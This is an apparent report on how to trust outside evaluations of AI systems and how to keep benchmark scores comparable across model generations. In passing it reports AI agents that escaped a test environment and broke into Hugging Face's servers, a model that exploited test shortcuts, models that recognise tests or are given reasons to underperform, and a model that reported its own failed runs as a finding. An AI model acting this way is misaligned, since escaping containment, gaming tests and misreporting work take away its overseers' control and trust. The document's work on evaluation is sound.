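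A developer that wants to announce AGI gains from a high score, so the errors to look for are those that inflate results, such as leaked questions, generous grading and unreported extra attempts. On tests for dangerous abilities, outsiders worry instead that a system will underperform, because the developer usually gains from a low score.

The most ambitious proposal, from Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) in *Frontier AI Auditing*, is for outside experts to check AI companies' safety and security claims using confidential information, much as accountants check a company's books. They write that developers now usually grant such access through individually negotiated contracts that the public rarely sees, and that developers can influence the timing, scope and publication of the results. Several co-authors work for organisations that assess AI systems, including METR, Apollo Research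 and Transluce, so they would benefit from more demand for audits. Even so, the paper's description of current practice fits the cases below.

### What an evaluator has to show

The table lists seven conditions for trusting an outside evaluator's number, and a sign that each one is missing.

| Condition | What a good report contains | Sign that it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Independence in money and staff | Funders, fees, shareholdings and recent employers | Readers learn about the developer's money from somebody else |
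| Access to the exact system | The version and settings, and whether customers get the same ones | The score drops when others test the released product |
| Private items | Who has seen the questions and the answers | The developer holds the answers |
| Scoring rules fixed beforehand | A dated plan with pass marks | Pass marks or exclusions first appear alongside the results |
| Freedom to publish bad results | The contract's terms on publication | Every published result flatters the developer |
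| Disclosure of conditions | Harness, tools, effort, attempts and budget | A bare percentage next to a model's name |
| A way for others to check | Raw answers, sample questions, a second evaluator | Nobody else can repeat any part of the test |

Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose their financial relationships and to wait before moving between working for an AI company and auditing one. They also want standard terms of engagement, because a company that can negotiate with several auditors may choose the most lenient. Disclosure reveals a conflict of interest but doesn't remove it. An evaluator that gets 60% of its income from one developer would have trouble surviving a dispute with that developer, however honest its staff are. A common fund that every developer paid into would reduce this dependence.

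The same proposal ranks audits on four levels by how much the auditor has to take on trust. Level 1 is the best of current practice, and the auditor still relies heavily on information from the company. At level 4 the auditor could rule out serious deception, but Brundage and colleagues don't think levels 3 and 4 are feasible yet. An evaluator who declared a system to be AGI today would therefore rely partly on the developer's word.

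How much access an outside evaluator needs depends on the ability being tested. A customer account is nearly enough for testing mathematics, but for long-term memory, often only the developer can confirm that nothing except the system's own memory carried over between sessions.

NAAIMES, a network of nine countries and the European Union, makes fixing the rules beforehand a central recommendation of *Best Practice* (2026), its guidance for third-party evaluators. Evaluators should define what they are measuring before they develop or run a test. Suppose a system scores at the 47th percentile for attention, and the evaluator then discovers that two tasks were faulty. Removing them raises the system to the 51st percentile. The two tasks may really have been faulty, but so may others that nobody re-examined because the system did well on them. The evaluator can avoid this bias by writing down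 a rule for discarding tasks and applying it before anyone sees the system's scores.

NAAIMES recommends using the same scoring criteria and graders for every model, but the instructions can differ if the aim is to find the best each model can do. An evaluator who adjusts the instructions along the way should record each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results. If software does the grading, the evaluator should also compare its grades with human grades on a representative sample of answers.

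If a developer can block publication, readers can reach the wrong conclusion even when every individual result is honest. Suppose five evaluators measure a system's memory and place it at the 41st, 45th, 48th, 52nd and 54th percentiles. The average is 48, just below the human median. If the developer allows only the two results above 50 to be published, readers will see an average of 53. Brundage and colleagues would let a company correct factual errors in a draft but not influence the draft's conclusions. A contract could give the company two weeks to point out errors and confidential information, after which it could not block publication.

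OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends that a report describe the system and the budget, state what claim the test supports, and explain how the evaluator checked for problems such as contamination and refusals. OpenAI has an interest in how outsiders test its models, but the examples support the advice.

METR's test of GPT-5.4 is one example. METR estimates how long a task a model can complete with a given reliability, measured by the time the task takes people. Its first estimate for GPT-5.4 was roughly 13 hours. People who reviewed the runs found that some of the model's successes came from shortcuts that exploited the test. Excluding those successes lowered the estimate to about six hours.

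The token budget can matter almost as much. When the UK's AI Security Institute raised the limit on one set of cybersecurity tests from 10 million tokens to 100 million, performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at 100 million. OpenAI recommends describing such a score as a lower bound. Models also increasingly recognise tests. When Apollo Research gave GPT-5.5 a reason to underperform, it found moderate or stronger signs of this recognition in 52% of samples, although the model still answered correctly.

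The last condition, letting others check the evaluation, conflicts with keeping the questions private. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry department, recommends as much transparency as possible by default and enough detail for other evaluators to replicate the test where feasible. An evaluator with private questions can still publish a sample of them, release old ones when it replaces them, and let a second evaluator run the full set under a confidentiality agreement. Brundage and colleagues add that findings should expire when the assumptions behind them no longer hold. For example, if a developer replaces the model behind a product in March, an audit from January no longer covers the system customers are using.

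### FrontierMath and OpenAI's money

In November 2024 the research group Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a collection of very hard, unpublished mathematics problems written by more than 60 mathematicians. On December 20, OpenAI said its new model o3 had solved about 25% of them, compared with under 2% for earlier models. The same day, Epoch added a line to its paper thanking OpenAI for its support. In January 2025 a contractor complained on the forum LessWrong that many of the mathematicians had not known about OpenAI's involvement when they contributed.

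Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, replied that the contract had barred Epoch from disclosing the partnership until around the time of o3's launch, and that Epoch should have negotiated harder. OpenAI had access to most of the problems and solutions, and had agreed only verbally not to train on them. Epoch later explained that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them.

Nobody has shown that OpenAI trained on the problems, and Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, said he believed the score was legitimate. But he said Epoch couldn't vouch for it until it had run its own test. A company that holds the answers can gain an advantage without training on them, by trying several versions of a model or harness and announcing the one that scores best.

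Epoch responded by disclosing who owned the problems and who could see them, and promised to tell future contributors from the start about funding and access. It also withheld the solutions to 50 problems from OpenAI to compare a model's results on those problems with its results on the rest.

A comparison based on 50 problems can detect only a large advantage. Suppose a model solves about 25% of problems whether or not OpenAI has the solutions. The standard error, or typical size of a chance error, is 6.1 percentage points for its score on the 50 problems, 2.7 for its score on the other 250, and about 6.7 for the difference between the two scores. The difference would have to exceed about 13 points before chance became an unlikely explanation, so Epoch could easily have missed an increase from 25% to 33% caused by leaked solutions.

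Epoch tested the released version of o3 in April 2025 and got about 10%. This doesn't prove that OpenAI's 25% was false. Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used a stronger harness, more computing power or a different subset of the problems, and ARC Prize reported that the released o3 was a different model from the one OpenAI had previewed in December. But customers who bought o3 because of the 25% did not get a system that performed that well under ordinary testing. Somebody outside OpenAI had to run the product to find this out, because the new disclosures about funding could not have revealed it.

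### How ARC Prize guards its tasks

ARC Prize reports leading scores only on tasks it has not published. For ARC-AGI-2, it has two such sets of 120 tasks (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, *ARC Prize 2025*, 2026). It tests commercial models on the semi-private set and acknowledges that those tasks could leak from the companies' servers. It uses the fully private set to calculate final scores in its competition. Entrants submit their systems to run on Kaggle without an internet connection, so the entrants never see the tasks.

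Having both a semi-private and a private set of tasks limits the damage from a leak, because a company that saved the semi-private tasks would still know nothing about the private ones. But the private set can test only systems that their developers are willing to hand over, which excludes nearly all the leading commercial models. An agreement to delete the tasks after the test would help, although an outsider can't easily confirm that the company deleted them.

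In 2025 ARC Prize worked with Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI to verify their new systems. It also checks harnesses from other developers. Poetiq published one for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, and ARC Prize confirmed that it raised the model's ARC-AGI-2 score from 31% to 54%, while the cost rose from $0.81 to $31 per task. Poetiq said that Claude Opus 4.5 improved by a similar amount. Chollet and colleagues attribute that second result to Poetiq, so readers can tell which result ARC Prize verified.

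Private tasks offer less protection if they closely resemble public ones. ARC Prize sends its puzzles to models as grids of numbers, and in the published pictures each number has its own colour. The instructions mention neither ARC-AGI nor colours. When ARC Prize tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model's reasoning correctly referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta. Chollet and colleagues conclude that the model's training data contained a lot of ARC material. They couldn't tell whether Google had done this deliberately or how much it had helped.

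The colours show why an evaluator needs access to more than final answers. A correct grid would have looked the same whether or not the model had seen the format before, but the reasoning showed that it had. The colours aren't evidence that any private task had leaked, since the public tasks use the same ones.

ARC Prize isn't entirely separate from the companies it tests. Google owns Kaggle, which hosts the competition, and Chollet and colleagues thank Kaggle for its critical role. They disclosed the relationship and still published the evidence about Gemini, which is mildly reassuring.

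### Testing many versions and publishing one

A developer can also inflate a score by choosing among results. In April 2025, Singh, Nan and colleagues published *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a study of Chatbot Arena. On this website, people ask two unnamed models a question and vote for the better answer. The site converts the votes into ratings, and a model rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of their contests.

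Singh and colleagues found that a few large companies had tested many private versions of their models on LMArena's site before choosing one to release. Meta tested 27 before it launched Llama 4. Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes with Meta and has its own models on the leaderboard, so they were not neutral. But LMArena did not deny that private testing took place.

In response to the study, LMArena said that any developer could test models before release, that this helped companies find the versions people liked, and that the public leaderboard listed only models that the companies went on to release. It also rejected the study's simulation of how much a company could gain, arguing that the simulation treated real differences between models as luck.

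Whether LMArena's reply succeeds depends on how much the versions differ. Suppose all 27 are equally good and each rating has a standard error of 8 points. The highest rating will typically be about two standard errors, or 16 points, too high. This lead will disappear if the site keeps collecting votes after the release, so LMArena is right about leads that come from luck.

If the versions also differ in how much voters really like them, with a standard deviation of 20 points, the ratings will have a standard deviation of √(20² + 8²), or 21.5 points. The best version will then typically rate about 43 points above the average one. Only about 6 of those points are luck. The other 37 will remain after any number of new votes, because voters do prefer that version. But a company that tested only one version would, on average, get none of those points. The leaderboard would compare one company's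 best of 27 with another's single attempt, and ordinary readers wouldn't know.

The version of a model that ranks highly on a leaderboard may not be the one people can use. In April 2025 Meta advertised a second-place LMArena rating for an "experimental" version of Llama 4 Maverick that it had adapted for conversation. The public version ranked 32nd when LMArena added it. LMArena said that Meta had not interpreted the leaderboard's policy as expected, and it changed the policy.

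Singh and colleagues proposed a public limit on the number of private versions and a ban on withdrawing scores. An evaluator testing a claim of AGI could go further by registering each version before testing it and publishing all the results. A reader who saw that only one of the 27 systems a developer submitted had passed would rightly ask for that system to be retested on new questions.

### The dispute over METR

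Evaluators who depend on a developer's permission can lose it, or worry that they will. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face's servers to get information for a task. OpenAI asked METR, a non-profit, to independently audit the incident, and METR published a detailed report in late August.

A few weeks later, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that Tomek Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the audit and that Mikita Balesni had also worked on the investigation. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a programme manager.

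OpenAI accused the researchers it fired of mishandling sensitive information. It told Forlini it had found a pattern of misconduct, but it gave no details and did not connect the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

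The researchers gave a different account in a joint letter on October 8 and in separate posts. Korbak said OpenAI had told him, verbally but not in writing, that it fired him over how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said the company had accused her of reading an executive's email. She said OpenAI had given her access to it for recruiting and had failed to remove the access when she asked. Balesni believed OpenAI had fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. According to the letter, he had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them.

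An outsider can't determine which account is right without seeing OpenAI's evidence. The company may have legal reasons for not publishing details about former employees, and the three have an interest in defending their reputations. The different reasons that Korbak and Wang report could reflect separate violations, as OpenAI's statement implies, or they could be pretexts.

The dispute still reveals a weakness in such audits. An evaluator inside a company's systems depends on employees to explain records, find data and answer questions. If they think speaking too freely to the evaluator could get them fired, they will probably tell it less, even if OpenAI had good reasons for these dismissals. The evaluator may not notice, because it doesn't know what they would otherwise have said. A written rule about what staff may share would protect both sides.

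In their letter, the researchers also worried that OpenAI might use the firings to justify ending its work with METR or sharply reducing outside auditors' access. OpenAI did not end the work, and on November 16 its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce to assess the company from the inside. The arrangements include protocols for resolving disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest and publishing findings. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project in which Transluce staff will work at OpenAI's offices and review the company's own tests for behaviour such as deception.

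On September 12, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged "employee level" access for outside researchers, but the pilot is much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of evaluators and notes that OpenAI invited them voluntarily, but he agrees that the pilot falls short of the pledge. He hopes it will lead to fuller access later. Whether the dismissals had anything to do with the narrower terms is unknown.

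### Access and independence

OpenAI could choose how much access to give because the arrangement was voluntary. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body for AI developers, likewise describes third-party assessments as work its members carry out "where appropriate". An evaluator who publishes a harsh report may not be given another assessment, and that risk can influence the wording of a report even if the company makes no threats.

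More independent evaluators usually know less about the system they are testing. An evaluator with only a customer account can publish what it likes, though the developer's terms of use may restrict testing. But it can't tell whether its private questions were in the training data, whether the developer is serving it the same model as other customers, or how many versions the developer tried first.

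Two evaluators could do better than one. The first would run all the cognitive tests on the public product without any agreement with the developer. The second would work inside the company and check what the first can't, such as the training data and the model's version. If a system passed the outside evaluator's tests but the inside evaluator found copies of the questions in its training data, readers would know not to trust the pass. If the developer later shut out the inside evaluator, readers would still have the outside evaluator's results.

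The inside evaluator can also protect itself through its contract. Before testing starts, the two sides can agree on how long its access will last, which staff it may talk to and the date by which it may publish. The contract should also let the evaluator announce that the company has ended its access early, so that the company couldn't do so quietly.

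## Keeping scores comparable across model generations

GPT-5's AGI Score of 57% is based on the tests that graders used in 2025. If another system scores 80% in 2027, the 23-point difference will measure progress only if the later tests are equally hard. They probably won't be, because tests of AI systems quickly stop being useful and each replacement changes what a percentage means.

### How tests wear out

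Epoch AI, the research group behind FrontierMath, finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years. Three of the hardest recent benchmarks are at or below the one-year end of that range. In the table, Tier 4 is the hardest part of FrontierMath, and both ARC-AGI-3 figures come from the standard harness.

| Test | Early score | Later score | Months between |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | 3%, o3 (May 2025) | 95.8%, GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | 18 |
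| FrontierMath Tier 4 | About 5%, best model at launch (July 2025) | 97.6%, GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 14 |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Under 1%, all leading models (March 2026) | 70.3%, GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | 8 |

OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes Tier 4 as saturated, and Epoch agreed. A new test can distinguish between the next models, but scores on it start again from near zero. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra had scores of 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2 and 70.3% on ARC-AGI-3. Because the model is the same, the 25-point difference reflects the tests.

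Tests can also change while keeping the same name. Epoch revised Tier 4 between the two scores in the table, so the 5% and the 97.6% come from somewhat different sets of problems. Some tests do need revising. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Epoch reviewed eight benchmarks and could verify only one. Three were flawed, and four didn't come with enough information to judge. But after a flawed test is corrected, new scores can't be compared directly with earlier ones.

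Dropping tasks has a similar effect. A test-maker who keeps removing whatever AI systems can do will keep reporting similar scores while the systems improve. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave AI models tasks from Epoch's own work and removed a basic chart-making task because Claude Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try. Fable 5.1 averaged 65% on the rest. If the chart task had stayed in as a twelfth task of equal weight and Fable 5.1 had received full marks on it, the average would have been about 68%.

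Leaked questions and better harnesses push scores up. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a paid professional. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the best agent scored 2.5% when the index came out, and Claude Fable 5 later scored 15.8%. The Center ran the newer models with a stronger harness, the software around the model, so the 13-point rise comes partly from the harness and partly from the model.

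### Rerunning old systems

An evaluator can separate the effect of the new harness from that of the newer model by running the old model with the new harness. If the old model, which originally scored 2.5%, scored 5% this way, the harness would account for 2.5 points of the overall increase and the newer model for the other 10.8. Similarly, when a test changes, the evaluator can give the new version to an old system, and any change in that system's score must come from the test.

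Companies eventually stop offering old models, and then outsiders can't run them on new tests. An evaluator can keep a copy of a model with downloadable weights and run it years later, so every evaluator should probably keep a few such models as permanent reference points. They are less useful for the hardest tests because they trail the leading models. In cybersecurity, Mantell and Stewart estimate that the best of them match the top closed models of six or seven months earlier.

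### Keeping shared questions or the same people

A new version of a test can also keep some of the old questions. Suppose a 2025 test has 200 questions, and the 2026 version keeps 50 of them and adds 150 new ones. System A gets 60% on the 2025 test, including 60% of the 50 shared questions. System B gets 60% on the 2026 test, with 40 of the 50 shared questions right (80%) and 80 of the 150 new ones (53%). Although their totals are equal, B is better than A, and the new questions are harder than the old ones.

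Fifty questions give only a rough answer, since the standard error of the 20-point difference is about 9 points. The shared questions also have to stay secret for years while evaluators send them to one company after another. If they leak, B's 80% will partly reflect memorization, and the new questions will look harder than they are.

Evaluators can also link two tests by giving both to the same people. Suppose 400 people take the old test and the new one. A system that scored 71% on the old test outscored 232 of them, putting it at the 58th percentile. On the new test, a score of 44% is higher than 232 people's scores, so the evaluator can treat it as equal to 71% on the old test. A later system that scores 62% on the new test and outscores 340 people is at the 85th percentile on either test.

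This method suits a cognitive-ability definition better than any other, because the definition already compares systems with people. However, a system that beats all 400 people can't score any higher, which is a serious drawback for tracking progress but not for checking whether a system matches people. The same 400 people may be hard to find again after a few years, but a new sample from the same population will work if both samples are large and random.

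### Linking tests with a curve

Item-response theory, which lets evaluators compare people who answered different questions, can do the same for AI systems. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, adapted it to whole benchmarks. They assume that a system's expected score on a test is

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the system's capability, D is the test's difficulty, and α is the slope, which controls how quickly scores rise with capability. If C equals D, the expected score is 50%. The curve is S-shaped, so scores change quickly near 50% and hardly at all near 0% or 100%.

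To get from a score back to a capability, the evaluator turns the formula round:

C − D = (1/α) ln(score / (1 − score))

Suppose α is 1 for both an old test and a new one. System A scores 88% on the old test, and ln(0.88/0.12) is about 2, so A's ability is about 2 units above the old test's difficulty. It scores 27% on the new test, and ln(0.27/0.73) is about −1, so its ability is about 1 unit below the new test's difficulty. The new test is therefore about 3 units harder than the old one.

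System B has taken only the new test and scored 50%, so its ability equals the new test's difficulty. That is 1 unit above A's ability and 3 units above the old test's difficulty, so B's expected score on the old test is 1/(1 + exp(−3)), or about 95%. The evaluator can now compare B's 50% with A's 88%, although the two systems never took the same test.

The method depends on invariance. Stata, a maker of statistical software, defines this to mean that if the statistical model fits the data exactly, a question's estimated difficulty shouldn't depend on who answered it, and a person's estimated ability shouldn't depend on which questions they were given. Real data never fit exactly, so evaluators have to check how much the estimates change when they leave out some systems or tests.

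### Why one shared system isn't enough

We can't estimate the slopes of the two tests from a single system that takes both. Suppose a weaker system scored 73% on the old test, 1 unit below A. If both slopes were 1, it should get about 12% on the new test. If it gets 5% instead, the gap between the two systems is about 2 on the new test, so the new test's slope is about 2. The tests then differ in difficulty by 2.5 units instead of 3, B is only half a unit above A, and B's expected score on the old test falls from 95% to 92%.

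Linking two tests through a single system can fail badly, as the ARC-AGI results show. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2 and 70.3% on ARC-AGI-3, which would make ARC-AGI-3 about 2.3 units harder if both slopes were 1. Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 31% on ARC-AGI-2 in late 2025, should then have scored about 4% on ARC-AGI-3. But when ARC-AGI-3 opened in March 2026, every leading model scored under 1%, including models newer than Gemini 3 Pro. ARC-AGI-3 may have a much steeper slope, partly because ARC Prize squares its measure of efficiency. It may also require an ability that ARC-AGI-2 does not, such as exploring without instructions, in which case no choice of slopes would make the link reliable.

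An early model and a recent one can be compared even if they never took the same test, provided that a chain of other models and tests connects them. This is why Epoch still includes old benchmarks such as GSM8K and WinoGrande, according to a comment on *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. Errors build up along the chain. If each of three links has an independent standard error of 0.3 units, the standard error across the whole chain is 0.3 × √3, or about 0.5 units.

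A saturated test makes a poor link. For a test of n equally hard questions with a slope of 1, the standard error of a system's estimated capability is roughly

1 / √(n × score × (1 − score))

With 100 questions, the standard error is 0.2 units for a system that scores 50% and 0.7 for one that scores 98%. Measuring the second system as precisely as the first would take about 13 times as many questions. Faulty questions make strong systems even harder to compare. If 3% of the official answers are wrong, a perfect system gets 97%, and no later system can do better.

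A designer could delay saturation by mixing easy and hard questions, but the results would be noisier at every level. *A benchmark is a sensor* points out that 1,000 questions of similar difficulty separate systems well within a narrow range. Spreading the same 1,000 over a wide range leaves few questions at each level.

When a test is very new and nearly every system scores close to zero, the curve is flat there too, and Ho and colleagues think their method tends to overestimate the test's difficulty. The true difficulty becomes clear only after some systems start to do well, which at the current rate of progress may be shortly before the test saturates.

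### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the 6,802 scores a complete table would have had. They left out any model with results on three or fewer benchmarks, because such models do little to connect the tests. They then adjusted every capability, difficulty and slope together until the predicted scores were as close as possible to the real ones.

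Benchmark scores alone don't determine the scale. Adding 5 to every capability and difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, and so does doubling them and halving the slopes. Ho and colleagues therefore set WinoGrande's difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1. On that scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has a capability of 2.65.

A system at zero on this scale has an expected score of 50% on WinoGrande, which is no better than guessing because each question has two possible answers. The basic formula doesn't account for guessing. Ho and colleagues note this problem and also try a less restrictive version.

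The numbers become more concrete when compared with METR's estimates of how long a task a model can complete. The two agree fairly well, and the fitted formula gives task lengths of about 4 minutes for GPT-4 and 3 hours for GPT-5. METR's estimates come from software tasks, so they don't show what a unit would mean for hearing or memory.

Epoch's public version, the Epoch Capabilities Index, now combines 41 benchmarks and uses a scale with larger numbers. The table gives some of its values as of September 1, 2026, with 90% intervals.

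| Model | Released | Index value | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8 to 130.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 | None |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 | 145.3 to 148.5 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | None |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 149.6 | 148.6 to 150.8 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 159.0 to 164.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3 to 165.8 |
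| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 161.6 | 158.9 to 164.7 |

Epoch gives no uncertainty intervals for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, evidently because it uses them to fix the scale. Their abilities are still uncertain, but that uncertainty shows up in the other models' intervals, which mostly widen with distance from these two. The interval is about 2 points wide for GPT-5.1, 6 for Fable 5 and 9 for GPT-4. One unit on the original scale equals roughly 24 index points.

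The last three models in the table are within a point of one another, and their intervals overlap almost completely. Overlap alone doesn't prove that two models are indistinguishable, because some errors affect both. If Epoch has overestimated the difficulty of a benchmark on which both did well, both scores are too high, but the difference between them may still be right. Epoch has since moved to a Bayesian model, which gives probabilities for the unknown values. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) lists direct comparison between AI models as one of its advantages.

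Researchers can use a linked scale to study questions that raw scores can't settle, such as whether progress is accelerating. A test with a steep slope saturates quickly even when progress is steady, so the jump from 3% to 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2 isn't enough to show an acceleration. On the index, Epoch finds that the best reasoning models have improved by 14 points a year since the first of them appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for the best non-reasoning models from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025. The speed-up is probably real, but the method can produce false positives. When Ho and colleagues tested their detector on simulated data with no acceleration, it reported one 38% of the time on average.

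A model's index value can also change over time. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives Fable 5.1 a value of 164, two points behind GPT-6 Astra. By October 23, Mantell and Stewart had Fable 5.1 at 166. New test results or a change of method could explain the difference. Anyone comparing two models should therefore take both values from the same edition of the index, rather than compare a new model's current value with an old model's value from last year.

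Two indexes that use the same method may not be comparable. The online notes *Epoch AI* describe a private version of Epoch's index that Anthropic built from Epoch's code, with about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few results connect the internal benchmarks to the public ones, so a value on Anthropic's index can't be treated as a value on Epoch's.

### Whether one scale is enough

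The formula treats each system as having a single capability. Ho and colleagues admit this is not literally true but defend it because it predicts scores well. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the predictions explained 81% of the variance on average. This is unsurprising, because models' scores tend to rise and fall together.

The prediction errors are more informative. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems. On GeoBench, which uses images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Google's Gemini models did better. Ho and colleagues treat this as weak evidence that the companies train for different strengths. A model may also greatly exceed its prediction on one public test because it saw the questions in training.

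Epoch's separate indexes for mathematics and software show differences between models that a single overall score can hide. In Lee's figures, GPT-6 Astra leads Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 overall, but Fable leads by 167 to 164 in software engineering. Astra's mathematics score was a record 170. It is harder to tell whether Astra is better at mathematics than at software, because each index has its own zero and unit.

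Epoch found a larger discrepancy when its staff graded AI models' output on Epoch's own tasks, such as designing graphics and planning research. They applied the same standards they use for people, and a score of 100% meant that Epoch could hand the task over to the model. In October, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both averaged 65%, consistent with their similar index values. Hong (2026) tested the next versions in November, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* The two models were about level at the top of the index, but Astra again averaged 65% and Fable scored 17 points higher.

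Chance could account for some of this gap. If the difference between two models varied from task to task with a standard deviation of 25 points, the average difference over the October round's 11 tasks would have a standard error of 7.5 points, and 17 points would be a little over twice that. The graders also judged by their own employer's taste. Even so, the gap is hard to reconcile with equal capability. On a test with WinoGrande's slope, 65% and 82% are 0.9 units apart, or about 21 index points, which is more than the distance from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5. The work test's slope would have to be more than 20 times as steep as WinoGrande's for the gap to correspond to one index point.

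A more likely explanation is that the index and the work test measure different things. Hong and colleagues point out that benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to grade, and that models did worse on open-ended work that needs judgement. In one October task, GPT-6 Astra set a text limit so low that 22% of its experimental runs returned no answer, then reported those failures as a finding about the models it was studying. A test with one correct answer per question would rarely catch this kind of mistake. None of the six models, including the two at the top of the index, met the employee standard in November.

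Other composite measures disagree about the same two models. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) puts Fable 5.2 first and GPT-6.2 Astra second. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, put Astra first overall but call it bad at software engineering. Their benchmark has 206 tasks, and they chose its 11 fields, from chip design to law, because they expect advanced AI to matter most there. Each ranking may be right for its own mix of tasks. A single scale makes results from different years comparable, but the people who select the tests still decide what it measures.

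### Linking one ability at a time

A cognitive profile would keep its ten abilities separate and link the tests for each one on its own scale. The evaluator could then replace a saturated hearing test without changing the scales for the other abilities. Epoch's mathematics index shows that this is possible where enough results exist, but mathematics is unusual. None of the 38 benchmarks that Ho and colleagues used tests hearing, speed or the ability to store new long-term memories.

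Each scale needs a lot of data. With M systems and T tests there are M capabilities, T difficulties and T slopes to estimate, less the two values that fix the scale, or

M + 2T − 2

unknowns. Ho and colleagues had 253 unknowns and 1,324 scores, about five scores for each. An evaluator with ten systems and four memory tests would have 16 unknowns. If only a fifth of the 40 possible scores existed, as in Ho and colleagues' table, there would be eight scores, and no method could recover 16 unknowns from them. Getting five scores per unknown with six tests would take 50 systems that had each taken all six, or 300 scores for one ability and 3,000 for ten.

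Evaluators would need fewer systems if they had results for individual questions, and most of those results could come from the people in the human baseline. If 400 people each answer 100 questions about an ability, the evaluator has 40,000 results from which to estimate how hard each question is. A new system then has to answer only enough of those questions to be placed on the same scale. Tests for people usually use this method, but Ho and colleagues avoided it mainly because few benchmarks publish results for individual questions.

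Questions may not be equally hard for people and AI systems. Suppose 90% of people answer a picture question correctly and 60% answer a word puzzle correctly, while AI systems get 50% and 80%. No single pair of difficulties fits both groups, so a system's place on the scale would depend on how many picture questions the test contained. Evaluators can look for such questions by estimating difficulty separately for people and for systems. They can then link versions of the test using only questions that keep roughly the same order of difficulty in both groups, though there may be few of these for some abilities.

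Long-term memory storage has a more basic obstacle, which is that GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero. Because the curve never reaches zero, these scores don't show how far below the test's level each model is. Easier tests would help, such as recalling three words after an hour's worth of other material. A system that passed this test but failed the 48-hour one could be placed on the scale, and readers could see progress long before memory storage added its first point to the AGI Score.

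### The AGI Score's moving ruler

Hendrycks and colleagues tell graders to use the best tests available at the time. This keeps the AGI Score from saturating, as it would with a fixed set of benchmarks, and from rewarding models that have memorised old questions. The standard is always a well-educated adult, so scores would stay comparable across tests if somebody measured adults on every new test and set the pass mark accordingly. But many of the present pass marks belong to particular benchmarks, so a grader who replaces a benchmark has to invent a new pass mark.

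Linking can carry a pass mark over from an old test to its replacement. Suppose a visual reasoning test has a pass mark of 80%, and results from systems that have taken both tests show that the new one is 1 unit harder, with slopes of 1. A system that scores 80% on the old test has an ability 1.4 units above that test's difficulty and 0.4 units above the new test's, which corresponds to a score of about 60% on the new test. Keeping the pass mark at 80% would therefore set a considerably higher standard than Hendrycks and colleagues did in 2025.

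Index values can't be reliably converted into AGI Scores, because the index doesn't measure three of the ten abilities. From GPT-4 to GPT-5, the index rose by 24 points and the AGI Score by 30. At the same rate, Claude Fable 5's index value of 162.5 would give an AGI Score of about 73%, whether or not the model could remember anything from one session to the next.

The most dependable remedy is to score an old system again whenever the tests change. Suppose GPT-5 takes the same new tests as the system that gets 80% in 2027, and GPT-5 gets only 50%. The newer system is then 30 points ahead, not 23, since the harder tests lowered GPT-5's score by 7 points. Graders can also compare GPT-5's old and new scores on each ability, since the new tests may be harder for vision and easier for reasoning.

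This requires access to GPT-5, which OpenAI may have withdrawn by then. Researchers could prepare now by grading two or three downloadable models on the 2025 tests, saving the weights, the test harness and every raw answer, and labelling the scores with the year of the tests. Nobody appears to have done this yet, and each benchmark that saturates or leaks in the meantime makes a later reconstruction less reliable.
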